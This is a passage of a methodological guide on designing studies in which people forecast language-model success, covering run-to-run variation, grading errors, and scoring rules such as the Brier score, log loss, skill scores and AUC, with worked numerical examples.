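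For some items, researchers can measure p directly, without sampling answers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reading the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, where the developer makes it available and the answer is the first thing the model writes. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability then depends on that reasoning.

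### When one draw is enough

One draw per item is enough to estimate an average over many items. In the pool of 1,000 questions above, chance shifts the total of 900 correct answers by about six or seven from one run to the next. That shift hardly matters when a study compares the average forecast with the average success rate, so Dreyfuss and Raux's single run per problem is adequate for that comparison.

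Data that give a stable overall score can still be unreliable for individual items. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. Its overall success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that one model answered between 61.0% and 64.3% of grade-school math problems correctly across repeated runs. In some pairs of runs, though, it got almost a tenth of the problems right in one run and wrong in the other.

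A striking example in a paper, such as a question that people gave the model a 95% chance of answering correctly but it got wrong, needs more than one run. If the true success rate is 95%, the model will fail about once in 20 runs, so a study that runs 200 such questions once each will have about ten failures to choose from. Running the question ten more times would show whether the forecast was wrong or the failure was unusual.

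Scoring forecasts against single outcomes also lowers correlations. Suppose item success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as in Miller's example, and a forecaster knows each one exactly. The correlation between the forecasts and single outcomes is only 0.58, and the AUC, the measure of discrimination, is 0.83 instead of 1. With ten draws per item, the correlation between the forecasts and the observed rates rises to 0.91. A correlation of 0.4 from single draws could therefore come from quite good forecasters. Using single draws does not bias the slope of a trend, however. If the true success rate falls by 20 points between easy and hard problems, single draws will also show a 20-point fall on average, but with more scatter.

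In the same example, Miller calculates that a second draw per question cuts the variance of a model's estimated average accuracy by a third. Four draws cut it by half, and no number of draws can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Adding questions is therefore better than adding draws when both are equally expensive. But in a forecasting study, each new question takes up every forecaster's time, while another draw adds only the price of running the model, so ten draws per question will often be a small part of the budget. A hundred questions with ten draws each still count as a hundred questions, not a thousand, when the researcher calculates the margin of error.

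### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

Outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, so a single draw is not enough. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy in its best run was 5 to 15 points higher than in its worst.

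GPT-4o's consistency differed greatly between tasks. It gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of 250 questions about whether a route returns to its starting point, but on only half of 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt. It got 44 of the mathematics questions right in every run and another 44 right in some runs but not all, so the answer key for that second group depended on which run the researcher used. Answers varied more when outputs were longer.

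*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of this variation to how companies run their models. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt sent twice can produce slightly different numbers inside the model.

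These differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when the two most likely candidates for the next token (a piece of text) are almost equally probable, because a small change can then reverse their order. *MarginGate* (2026) confirms that such switches are rare and happen at near-ties. But the model continues from whichever token it picked, so a single switch can change the rest of the answer.

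Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

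Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can use a fix for run-to-run variation, such as the one LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes for SGLang, a widely available program for running models. These researchers also need to keep the number format the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware when they switched between two common 16-bit formats.

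Commercial models may not have a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends and returns no error message. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. A researcher could therefore report "temperature 0" in a paper without knowing that the setting had no effect. Some companies let users fix the random seed instead, but Cohere, a language model developer, warns that updates to its model may invalidate the seed.

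Even if setting the temperature to zero removed all variation, it would often be the wrong choice, because it changes the behavior that people are predicting. Miller gives an example with true/false questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 33% and 100%. At the normal temperature, the model is right 67% of the time. At zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question with a success rate above 50% right and the rest wrong, which raises its accuracy to 75%. Forecasters who correctly expected 67% from the product they use would look 8 points too pessimistic. Researchers should run the target model at the settings its users have and measure the variation by sampling repeated answers to each question.

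### Variation from the wording of the prompt

Small changes in a prompt can also change the answer, and Wang lists prompt formatting as another source of noise in test results. Whether a study should count this as randomness depends on what the forecasters see. Suppose a request has three equally common phrasings, and the model succeeds on 100%, 90% and 20% of runs with them. Its average success rate is 70%.

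A forecaster who knows only the task can do no better than predict 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. One who also sees the exact wording and knows the model perfectly can predict 100%, 90% or 20%, depending on the wording, which lowers the expected score to 0.083. More than half of the apparent randomness therefore came from differences in wording that the first forecaster couldn't see.

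If forecasters see the full prompt, the researcher should use exactly that prompt for every draw, so that run-to-run variation is the only randomness in the outcome. This suits studies of whether people can predict a response to a message they are about to send. If forecasters see only a description, such as "solving a quadratic equation", they also have to allow for differences in wording. The researcher should collect several natural wordings, ideally from people who would make such a request, and tell forecasters that the outcome is an average over them. Using only the researcher's own wording would score people on a detail they couldn't know. Forecasters should also see any instructions the researcher adds to the prompt, such as one telling the model to reply with a single letter.

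The correction for k draws still works if the researcher picks a new wording at random for each draw. If five wordings get two draws each, the ten draws are not independent, because both draws with a bad wording tend to fail. The researcher should then average the draws for each wording, calculate the sample variance of the five averages, and subtract a fifth of that variance from the squared difference.

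### Turning text into outcomes

How variable a model appears depends partly on the rule used to grade its outputs. On a task about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten of Atil and colleagues' runs on 95% of the questions, but the ten replies were not all word-for-word identical on any question. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared 50 repeated outputs for each input. When a second language model judged whether the outputs meant the same thing, they agreed more than 99% of the time. A study should treat outputs as different outcomes only when they differ in what its forecasters are trying to predict, which is seldom the exact wording.

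The simplest automatic grader is a program that looks for the answer in an expected place. It grades the same text the same way every time, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "one half" instead of "0.5". A language model grader can handle such cases, but its judgments may vary between runs, and it may make the same mistakes as the target model. Human graders can deal with unclear replies and notice errors in the answer key, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Knowing the forecasters' predictions may also bias them.

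It is sensible to grade every reply automatically, then have two people independently check a random sample of the replies marked correct and another of those marked incorrect. The checkers shouldn't see the forecasts or the automatic grades. The paper can then report how often the automatic grading makes each kind of mistake.

Even a low rate of grading errors affects the scores. If the grader mislabels 3% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones, a forecaster who is right about every real outcome will have a measured accuracy of 97%. In general, a forecaster with real accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, where e is the grading error rate. With a 3% error rate, the ceiling in the earlier example falls from 94% to 91.4%, and the model's measured success rate falls from 90% to 87.6%.

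The effect on failures is much larger. In that example, the grader marks 27 of the 900 correct answers as wrong and 3 of the 100 wrong answers as right. The study then records 124 failures, of which 27, or 22%, are really successes. If the model gets 980 questions right, about 29 of the 49 recorded failures are grading mistakes. As the model improves, people who seem to have missed a failure are more likely to have predicted correctly. Researchers should check every recorded failure by hand, along with a sample of the successes, so that they correct grading mistakes in both directions.

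Repeated draws reduce the effect of random grading errors but not of errors in the answer key. If the grader makes random mistakes on 3% of draws, a question that the model always gets right has a measured success rate of 97%, and a forecast of 100% has a corrected error of 0.0009. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, the model will appear to fail those questions on every draw. This adds 0.03 to the average error of a forecaster who is right about every real outcome, however many times the researcher runs the model.

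### Behaviors that never appear

Some studies ask about rare behavior, such as whether a model will reveal a password it has promised to keep secret. A researcher may run the model many times without seeing the behavior, but that doesn't show that its probability is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no occurrences in 100 runs, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. With none in 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.3%.

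Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a leak at 1% per draw and another says it will never happen. If the rate is 1%, 100 draws will contain no leak 37% of the time, so finding none doesn't prove the first forecaster wrong. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 draws without a leak.

The limit applies only to the conditions the researcher sampled. A thousand draws on one prompt give little information about other prompts. One draw on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, without a leak, puts the average rate below 3%, but the model might still leak the password every time on one prompt in 50. If the behavior depends mainly on the prompt, ten draws on each of ten prompts may give little more information than ten draws in total, for which the limit is about 26%. Drawing at temperature zero doesn't help, because most of the runs will repeat one another.

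Grading errors can completely obscure how often a behavior occurs. If a grader wrongly reports a leak in 3% of harmless replies, a model that never leaks the password will appear to do so about 30 times in 1,000 draws. For rare behavior, someone has to read every reply the grader flags.

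## Eliciting forecasts and scoring them

Two people with the same belief about a model may give different forecasts if they understand the question differently, or if one of them notices that another number would earn a better score. Careful wording addresses the first problem, and a scoring rule that rewards people for reporting what they believe addresses the second.

### Asking for the forecast

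A person who is asked "Will the AI get this right?" has to guess which AI the question is about, whether it can search the web, and what counts as right. A clearer question would be: "We sent this question once to [model and version], in a new conversation, with default settings and no web search. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that its final answer matched the answer key?"

A forecast about one recorded answer can differ from a forecast about the share of many answers that will be correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model knows a fact and gives it every time, and a 30% chance that it never does. The forecaster will say 70% for a single answer, but may say 100% when asked what share of 100 answers will be correct, because that is the most likely share. If the researcher scores forecasts by their squared difference from the observed share, the expected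 penalty is 0.30 for saying 100% and 0.21 for saying 70%. A study that scores forecasts against several answers should therefore ask for the share the forecaster expects on average. It could also ask how likely one answer picked at random is to be correct, which has the same best response and is easier to understand.

Asking for a probability is better than asking for a yes or no, which records only which side of 50% a person is on. If a model succeeds on 90% of questions, a well-informed forecaster may say "yes" to every one, even if they think the model is much more likely to fail on some than on others.

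Hong and Roth's scale, a guess plus a confidence rating from 1 to 5, keeps more information. A researcher can order the replies from a confident no to a confident yes and measure discrimination. But a 4 might mean 70% or 95%, so the researcher can't calculate a Brier score or check calibration. Knowing how often guesses marked 4 were right doesn't show whether participants were overconfident, because they never gave a percentage. Pooling participants also adds noise, since one person's 3 may be another's 5. If a study needs a yes-or-no guess, the researcher can then ask how sure the person is, from 50% to 100%, and treat a "no" at 80% as a 20% forecast of "yes".

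A scale with ten-point steps is accurate enough for most purposes. Rounding moves a forecast by at most five points, which adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. But the scale is too coarse for rare behavior, because someone who believes a model will leak a password on 2% of runs would have to enter 0%.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score comes from a dispute about weather forecasts. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could sometimes get a better rating by predicting something other than what they expected. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that would give them no reason to do so. Log loss dates back at least to a 1951 lecture by the statistician I. J. Good, published in 1952 and reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), which suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates.

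Under a proper scoring rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007).

The formula derived earlier shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. For someone who believes that the model will succeed with probability p, and reports f, the expected score is

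(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe, and a report that is off by d adds d² to that penalty.

For log loss, the expected score is −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Its slope with respect to f is

−p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (f − p) / (f(1 − f)).

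The slope of the expected loss is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above p, so the minimum is again at f = p.

It might seem simpler to score the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 70% costs 0.3 if the model succeeds and 0.7 if it fails. The expected cost is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − 2p)f.

With p = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4f, which is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1.0. Because the formula is linear in f, the best report is always at one end of the scale, 1 for any belief above 50% and 0 for any belief below, as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, asks students to show. A paper that ranks people by mean absolute error against single outcomes will therefore place someone who says 100% every time above someone who correctly says 70%.

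The share of correct yes-or-no guesses has a milder version of the problem. It is proper, because nobody gains by naming the outcome they think less likely, but it isn't strictly proper. Someone who thinks an outcome is 70% likely gets the same score by reporting 51% or 100%.

Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his score ran from 0 to 2. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale used here. Readers comparing two papers should check that they use the same scale.

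### Brier score or log loss

Both scores reward honesty, but they can rank the same forecasters differently. In the earlier example with forecasters A and B, the model got nine of ten questions right. Suppose forecaster C gives each of the nine successes about a 90.5% chance, for a log loss of 0.1 on each, and gives the question the model fails a 99.9% chance of success. Forecaster D says 50% every time.

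| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90% every time | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| B: lower forecasts, failure at 20% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| C: good forecasts, one confident miss | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| D: 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.69 |

C comes second by Brier score and last by log loss. On the failed question, C gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.001, and −ln 0.001 is 6.908. C's average log loss is therefore (9 × 0.1 + 6.908) / 10 = 0.78, which is worse than if C had said 50% on every question. If C had said 90% on the failed question, the log loss would have been 0.32 and the Brier score 0.09. Raising that forecast from 90% to 99.9% more than doubled the log loss but added only 0.02 to the Brier score, because the Brier score for a single forecast cannot exceed 1.

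The difference is also large for small errors. If a model succeeds 50% of the time and someone says 54%, the error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score and 0.003 to the expected log loss. If the model succeeds 99% of the time and someone says 95%, they expect five failures per hundred instead of one. This error also adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but it adds 0.025 to the expected log loss, about eight times as much as in the first case.

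Whether this should matter depends on what people will do with their forecasts. Suppose a user loses 1 unit by missing a wrong answer and c units by checking an answer. The user should check whenever the chance of failure is above c. A user who acts on a forecast will sometimes check needlessly and sometimes miss an error. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the user's average loss exceeds that of someone who knows which answers are wrong by half the Brier score. Log loss corresponds to the same calculation with each value of c weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)), so c = 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as c = 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery describe the general result, which links every proper score for yes/no events to a set of weights on such decisions.

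The Brier score therefore suits ordinary uses, where the effort of checking outputs varies from person to person. Log loss is better where the difference between one failure in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, such as for a model that handles passwords or drug doses. It also suits gamblers. As MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, someone who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt, so an infinite penalty can be accurate.

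Log loss and the Brier score can also rank forecasts differently when there are more than two possible answers, as in a study where people predict which option a model will choose. MacKay's example is a football match that Brazil wins. One forecast gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better log loss, 0.60 against 0.69, because it gave the actual result a higher probability. But the first has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20 in MacKay's halved version, because it spread the remaining probability more evenly. Log loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, so a researcher who wants to know how strongly people expected the model's actual choice should use it, or at least report it next to the Brier score.

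### Clipping extreme forecasts

A forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen has an infinite log loss, and one such forecast makes the study's average infinite. Researchers therefore usually clip forecasts, for example by raising any below 1% to 1% and lowering any above 99% to 99%.

The choice of limit can decide who wins. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly. One person says 100% every time and another says 95%. The cautious person's average log loss is 0.081 under each of these limits:

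| Forecasts kept at least this far from 0 and 1 | Log loss of the person who says 100% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.070 |
| 0.000000000000001 | 0.345 |
| No limit | Infinite |

The person who was always certain scores better than the cautious one with either of the first two limits, but four times worse with the third, a tiny number that a programmer might choose only to prevent an error message. Readers therefore need to know the limit to interpret the log loss a paper reports.

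Clipping also weakens the incentive to be precise. With a limit of 99%, a person who believes 99.7% loses nothing by saying 100%, so the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. It is better to choose the limits before collecting forecasts and to match them to the form. On a form that takes whole percentages, 100% could stand for anything above 99.5%, which suggests limits of 0.5% and 99.5%. The form could instead reject 0% and 100% and explain why. MacKay notes that statisticians call the principle of avoiding these two values Cromwell's rule. If the researcher does clip, the paper should say how many forecasts this changed and whether another limit would change the result.

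### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. The researcher groups the forecasts by stated probability, then compares each group's success rate with that probability to measure calibration and with the overall success rate to measure discrimination.

Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts using three different numbers, and the model succeeds on 80 questions.

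| Forecast | Questions | Correct | Success rate | Squared gap from forecast | Squared gap from overall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |
| Average, weighted by questions | | | | 0.00575 | 0.01750 |

The first average, 0.00575, is the calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability. The second, 0.0175, measures discrimination, and they call it resolution. The third part, outcome uncertainty, is the overall success rate times the failure rate, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The Brier score is

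calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty = 0.00575 − 0.0175 + 0.16 = 0.14825.

Most of the score comes from the last part. The forecaster can't influence it, and it isn't the same as the model's randomness between runs.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to get the same three numbers. It takes the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the originals (0.14825 in the example), a corrected set that replaces each forecast with its group's actual success rate (0.1425), and a constant forecast of the overall rate (0.16). Calibration error is the first score minus the second, discrimination is the third minus the second, and outcome uncertainty is the third. The same subtractions work for other scores. For log loss, calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.0195 − 0.0501 + 0.5004 = 0.4698.

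Separating calibration from discrimination shows what kind of help forecasters need. Brier's paper includes 85 rain forecasts from the Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their numbers were much too high. This fault is the easier one to fix because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. If a company's staff say 95% when the model succeeds 80% of the time, the company can tell them their forecasts are too high. But if they give the same forecast to questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, adjusting the numbers will not help.

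Small samples make both parts look too large. Even if the forecasts of 95%, 80% and 40% in the example had been exactly right, chance would have produced a calibration error of 0.0045 on average with 100 questions. The observed 0.00575 is only slightly higher, so it's weak evidence of poor calibration. In the extreme case where every forecast is a different number, each group contains one question, its success rate is 0% or 100%, and the forecaster appears to have perfect discrimination. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* argues more generally that the split calculated from a sample is too optimistic about how well corrected forecasts would do.

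Researchers often respond by sorting forecasts into wider bins, such as 80% to 90%. If they then replace each forecast with its bin's average, the three parts add up to the Brier score of those averages, which generally differs from the Brier score of the original forecasts. Siegert's subtractions always add up to the original Brier score, provided the first score uses the original forecasts. With either method, the paper should report the bins and the number of forecasts in each.

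### Individual and group scores

A researcher with 50 forecasts for each question can either score each person and average the 50 scores, or average the 50 forecasts and score the result. The second method gives a better score whenever the forecasters disagree, even if none of them knows anything about the model.

Suppose one person gives a question 60% and another gives it 100%. If the model succeeds, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08, while their average forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If the model fails, their scores are 0.36 and 1, which average 0.68, while the average forecast scores 0.64. The gain is 0.04 in both cases. In general,

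average member's Brier score = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

The variance doesn't depend on the outcome, so the gain is certain in advance. If 50 people's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points on every question, averaging them lowers the Brier score by 0.04, more than twice the discrimination term in the example above.

Averaging also improves log loss, for the reason MacKay gives for group averages in general. Log loss is convex, so when forecasts differ, the average forecast has a lower loss than the individual forecasts have on average. In the example, if the model fails, the person who said 100% has an infinite log loss, while the average forecast of 80% has a log loss of 1.61.

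None of this means that the group beats its best member, and none of it applies to majority votes. If 60% of people guess wrong on a question, the majority is wrong, while the average member is right 40% of the time.

The average individual score is the relevant one for a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot, because that person has only one forecast. A company that polls its staff before deploying a model can use the group's averaged forecast, so the score of that forecast is more relevant. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. If a paper compares the averaged forecast of 50 members of the public with one expert's forecast, part of the public's advantage comes from averaging. Averaging also improves the score more for groups whose members disagree more. Papers should report both scores for every group.

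### Paying for accuracy

Researchers often pay for accurate forecasts so that participants think harder. The simplest scheme that rewards honest forecasts is a bonus that falls linearly as the Brier score rises, for example $2 minus $2 times the score. Paying only for scores below a threshold can reward dishonest forecasts instead. Suppose a participant believes the model has a 70% chance of success, and the researcher pays for any Brier score below 0.05. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.09 at best, so it never earns the bonus. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the model succeeds, so by the participant's own estimate it has a 70% chance of earning the bonus.

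A prize for the best forecaster causes similar trouble. MacKay describes leading a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York, England, and switching to more cautious forecasts with a few games left to avoid being overtaken. The new forecasts turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been submitting all along. People who are behind have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for luck. Collecting all forecasts before revealing any outcomes prevents people from reacting to their rank, but someone who wants to finish first may still gamble.

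Even with a proportional bonus, people's forecasts can depend on their attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes uncertain income can make the payment steadier by moving their forecast toward 50%, where the Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, avoids this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score, so a participant who reports probability f that the model will succeed has a chance of 1 − (1 − f)² if it succeeds and 1 − f² if it fails. Anyone who wants the best overall chance at the prize should report honestly, regardless of how they feel about risk.

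In practice, explaining this rule in detail made people less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students at the University of Pittsburgh the exact probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report the chance of red. The right answer was on the screen, so any other answer was false. All groups heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but only some saw the numbers behind this claim.

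| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that accurate reports were best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Many of the false reports in the first group were too close to 50%, and the payoffs may explain why. With a true probability of 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Reporting 70% instead of 80% therefore lowers the overall chance by one percentage point, worth eight cents, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by 15 points. One participant wrote about staying near 50% because it secured a 75% chance of winning either way. Another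 group started without the numbers but saw their chances after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

The distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an older experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants weren't given details of the payment, the researchers found the original result that men were more overconfident and that this helped explain the gap. When participants were given the details, the difference in confidence disappeared. In a study of language models, a pull toward 50% would make people appear to underestimate a model that succeeds 90% of the time.

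Other experiments have found the same problem. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews experimental tests and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an online comparison of methods, reports that the binarized rule did poorly among people at every level of numerical skill. Simply asking people what they thought may have worked as well or better, at lower cost.

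For most forecasting studies, it is therefore sensible to offer a small bonus under a proper scoring rule, tell participants that an accurate report gives them the best chance of earning it, and provide the formula on request. In the Pittsburgh group that received only the statement, one participant in 60 asked for the details. Researchers should also withhold payment results until the end, because participants can work out the incentives from feedback. Even then, some reports will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. In one experiment where participants only had to repeat a number, a fifth of the reports were wrong.

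### Matching the score to the question

Researchers should name the main score before they see the outcomes and choose it based on what the study is meant to find out. If they calculate several scores and then pick one to emphasize, they can nearly always find a result they like.

| Question | Score to report |
|---|---|
| Do people think the model is better or worse than it is? | Average forecast minus success rate |
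| When people say 80%, is the model right 80% of the time? | Success rate for each level of forecast, with Murphy's calibration term |
| Can people tell which questions the model will fail? | AUC, or Murphy's discrimination term |
| How accurate are the forecasts overall? | Brier score, with its three parts |
| Do people recognize very rare or nearly certain behavior? | Log loss, with the clipping limit |
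| How strongly did people expect the option the model chose? | Log loss over all the options |
| How well would one user do alone? | Average of the individual scores |
| How well would a panel do? | Score of the averaged forecast |

If the decision is known, calculating the loss from that decision directly is more informative than any of these. Suppose missing an error is ten times as bad as checking an answer. The researcher can assume that people check every answer they give less than a 90% chance of being correct, then count one point for each check and ten for each error they would miss. Two forecasters who are on the same side of 90% for every answer will have the same total, even if their Brier scores are far apart.

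## Base rates and the baselines to beat

If a target model answers 90% of the items correctly, someone who predicts "correct" every time will be 90% accurate without reading a question. Forecasters who are 88% accurate on those items have done worse than this simple rule. On items the model gets right half the time, the rule is only 50% accurate, and 88% would be impressive. Readers can't judge an accuracy figure without the base rate, so researchers should report the accuracy of simple rules next to that of their forecasters.

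### The skill score

A skill score builds this comparison into the number. It is the share of a baseline's error that the forecasts remove:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' score / baseline's score).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as good as the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have a negative skill. For the Brier score, the usual baseline forecasts the base rate p on every item, which scores p(1 − p). A Brier score of 0.12 can then be good or bad:

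| Base rate | Baseline's Brier score | Skill of a Brier score of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | −1.53 |

For this reason, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing raw Brier scores between models. Their benchmark, *PredictaBoard*, evaluates programs that predict where language models fail. It uses a related score, published by Winkler in 1994, that also gives 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always forecasting the model's average success.

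Some papers make the comparison easy by including a constant forecast in their results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the constant forecast has a Brier score of about 0.25, because the test set is split evenly between the two outcomes. The classifier Ibis0 scored 0.177, for a skill of 0.29 relative to the constant forecast. If the base rate had been 90%, the same score would have given a skill of −0.97.

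In terms of Murphy's three parts of the Brier score, the skill score equals discrimination minus calibration error, divided by outcome uncertainty. In the earlier example of 100 forecasts at 95%, 80% and 40%, this is (0.0175 − 0.00575) / 0.16 = 0.07. The forecaster removed 7% of the baseline's error, and perfect calibration would have raised that to 11%.

Forecasters can know something about the items and still have negative skill, because getting the average wrong also lowers their score. Someone who says 80% every time when the base rate is 90% scores 0.10, a skill of −0.11, purely because of that error. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the test's own base rate, which forecasters usually don't know. Researchers who want to test only knowledge of individual items can tell forecasters the base rate before they start.

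If the study scores forecasts against single runs, forecasters usually cannot reach a skill of 1. In the earlier pool where the best possible accuracy was 94%, a forecaster who knew every item's success rate would have an expected Brier score of 0.042, compared with 0.09 for the baseline. The highest attainable skill is therefore 0.53, so a skill of 0.4 is about three quarters of the maximum.

The skill score becomes erratic when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With a 99% base rate, the baseline scores 0.0099, so forecasts that score only 0.005 worse have a skill of about −0.5. With a base rate of 0% or 100%, the baseline makes no errors and the skill score is undefined. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so ranking models by predictability alone would put it first.

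### Balanced accuracy and the area under the curve

Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes that forecasters predicted as successes and the share of failures they predicted as failures. A forecaster who always predicts success gets every success right and every failure wrong, and so scores 50% whatever the base rate. When there are more than two possible answers, balanced accuracy averages the share predicted correctly for each answer. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), for example, averages over all the answers that occur in the reference data.

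Balanced accuracy can reward people for giving answers they don't believe. In the earlier pool of 800 easy-looking questions with a 95% success rate and 200 hard-looking ones with a 70% success rate, the model is more likely to succeed than fail on each question. A well-informed forecaster who has to say "correct" or "wrong" will therefore say "correct" each time, for an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Calling all the hard-looking questions "wrong" instead would correctly predict 60 of the 100 failures and 760 of the 900 successes. This would lower accuracy to 82% but raise balanced accuracy to 72%.

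In general, predicting "wrong" whenever the model's chance of success is below the base rate, here 90%, maximizes balanced accuracy. It is better to collect probabilities and apply a cut-off chosen in advance than to expect participants to work out this rule themselves.

The AUC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, doesn't require choosing a cut-off because it uses all of them. For each cut-off, the researcher flags all items with forecasts below it, then plots the share of failures flagged against the share of successes flagged. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If forecasts take only two values, only one cut-off is useful, and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy at that cut-off. In the example above, both are 0.72.

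Neither measure depends on the base rate, so both are useful for comparing models with different success rates. For the same reason, neither shows how useful the forecasts are in practice. Suppose a cut-off flags 70% of the failures and 20% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. If the model fails on 500 of 1,000 items, a user who checks every flagged answer will check 450 and find 350 errors. If it fails on only 10 of the 1,000, the user will check 205 and find seven.

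AUC also doesn't measure calibration. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a model called Laya gave its chosen answers an average probability of 72% on a set of diagnostic cases but got only 9.6% right. Dividing all its probabilities by seven would nearly close this gap without changing the AUC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

AUC also does not show how many failures it is based on. With only four, each failure determines a quarter of the result. The same paper did not assess discrimination where there were only four failures per language.

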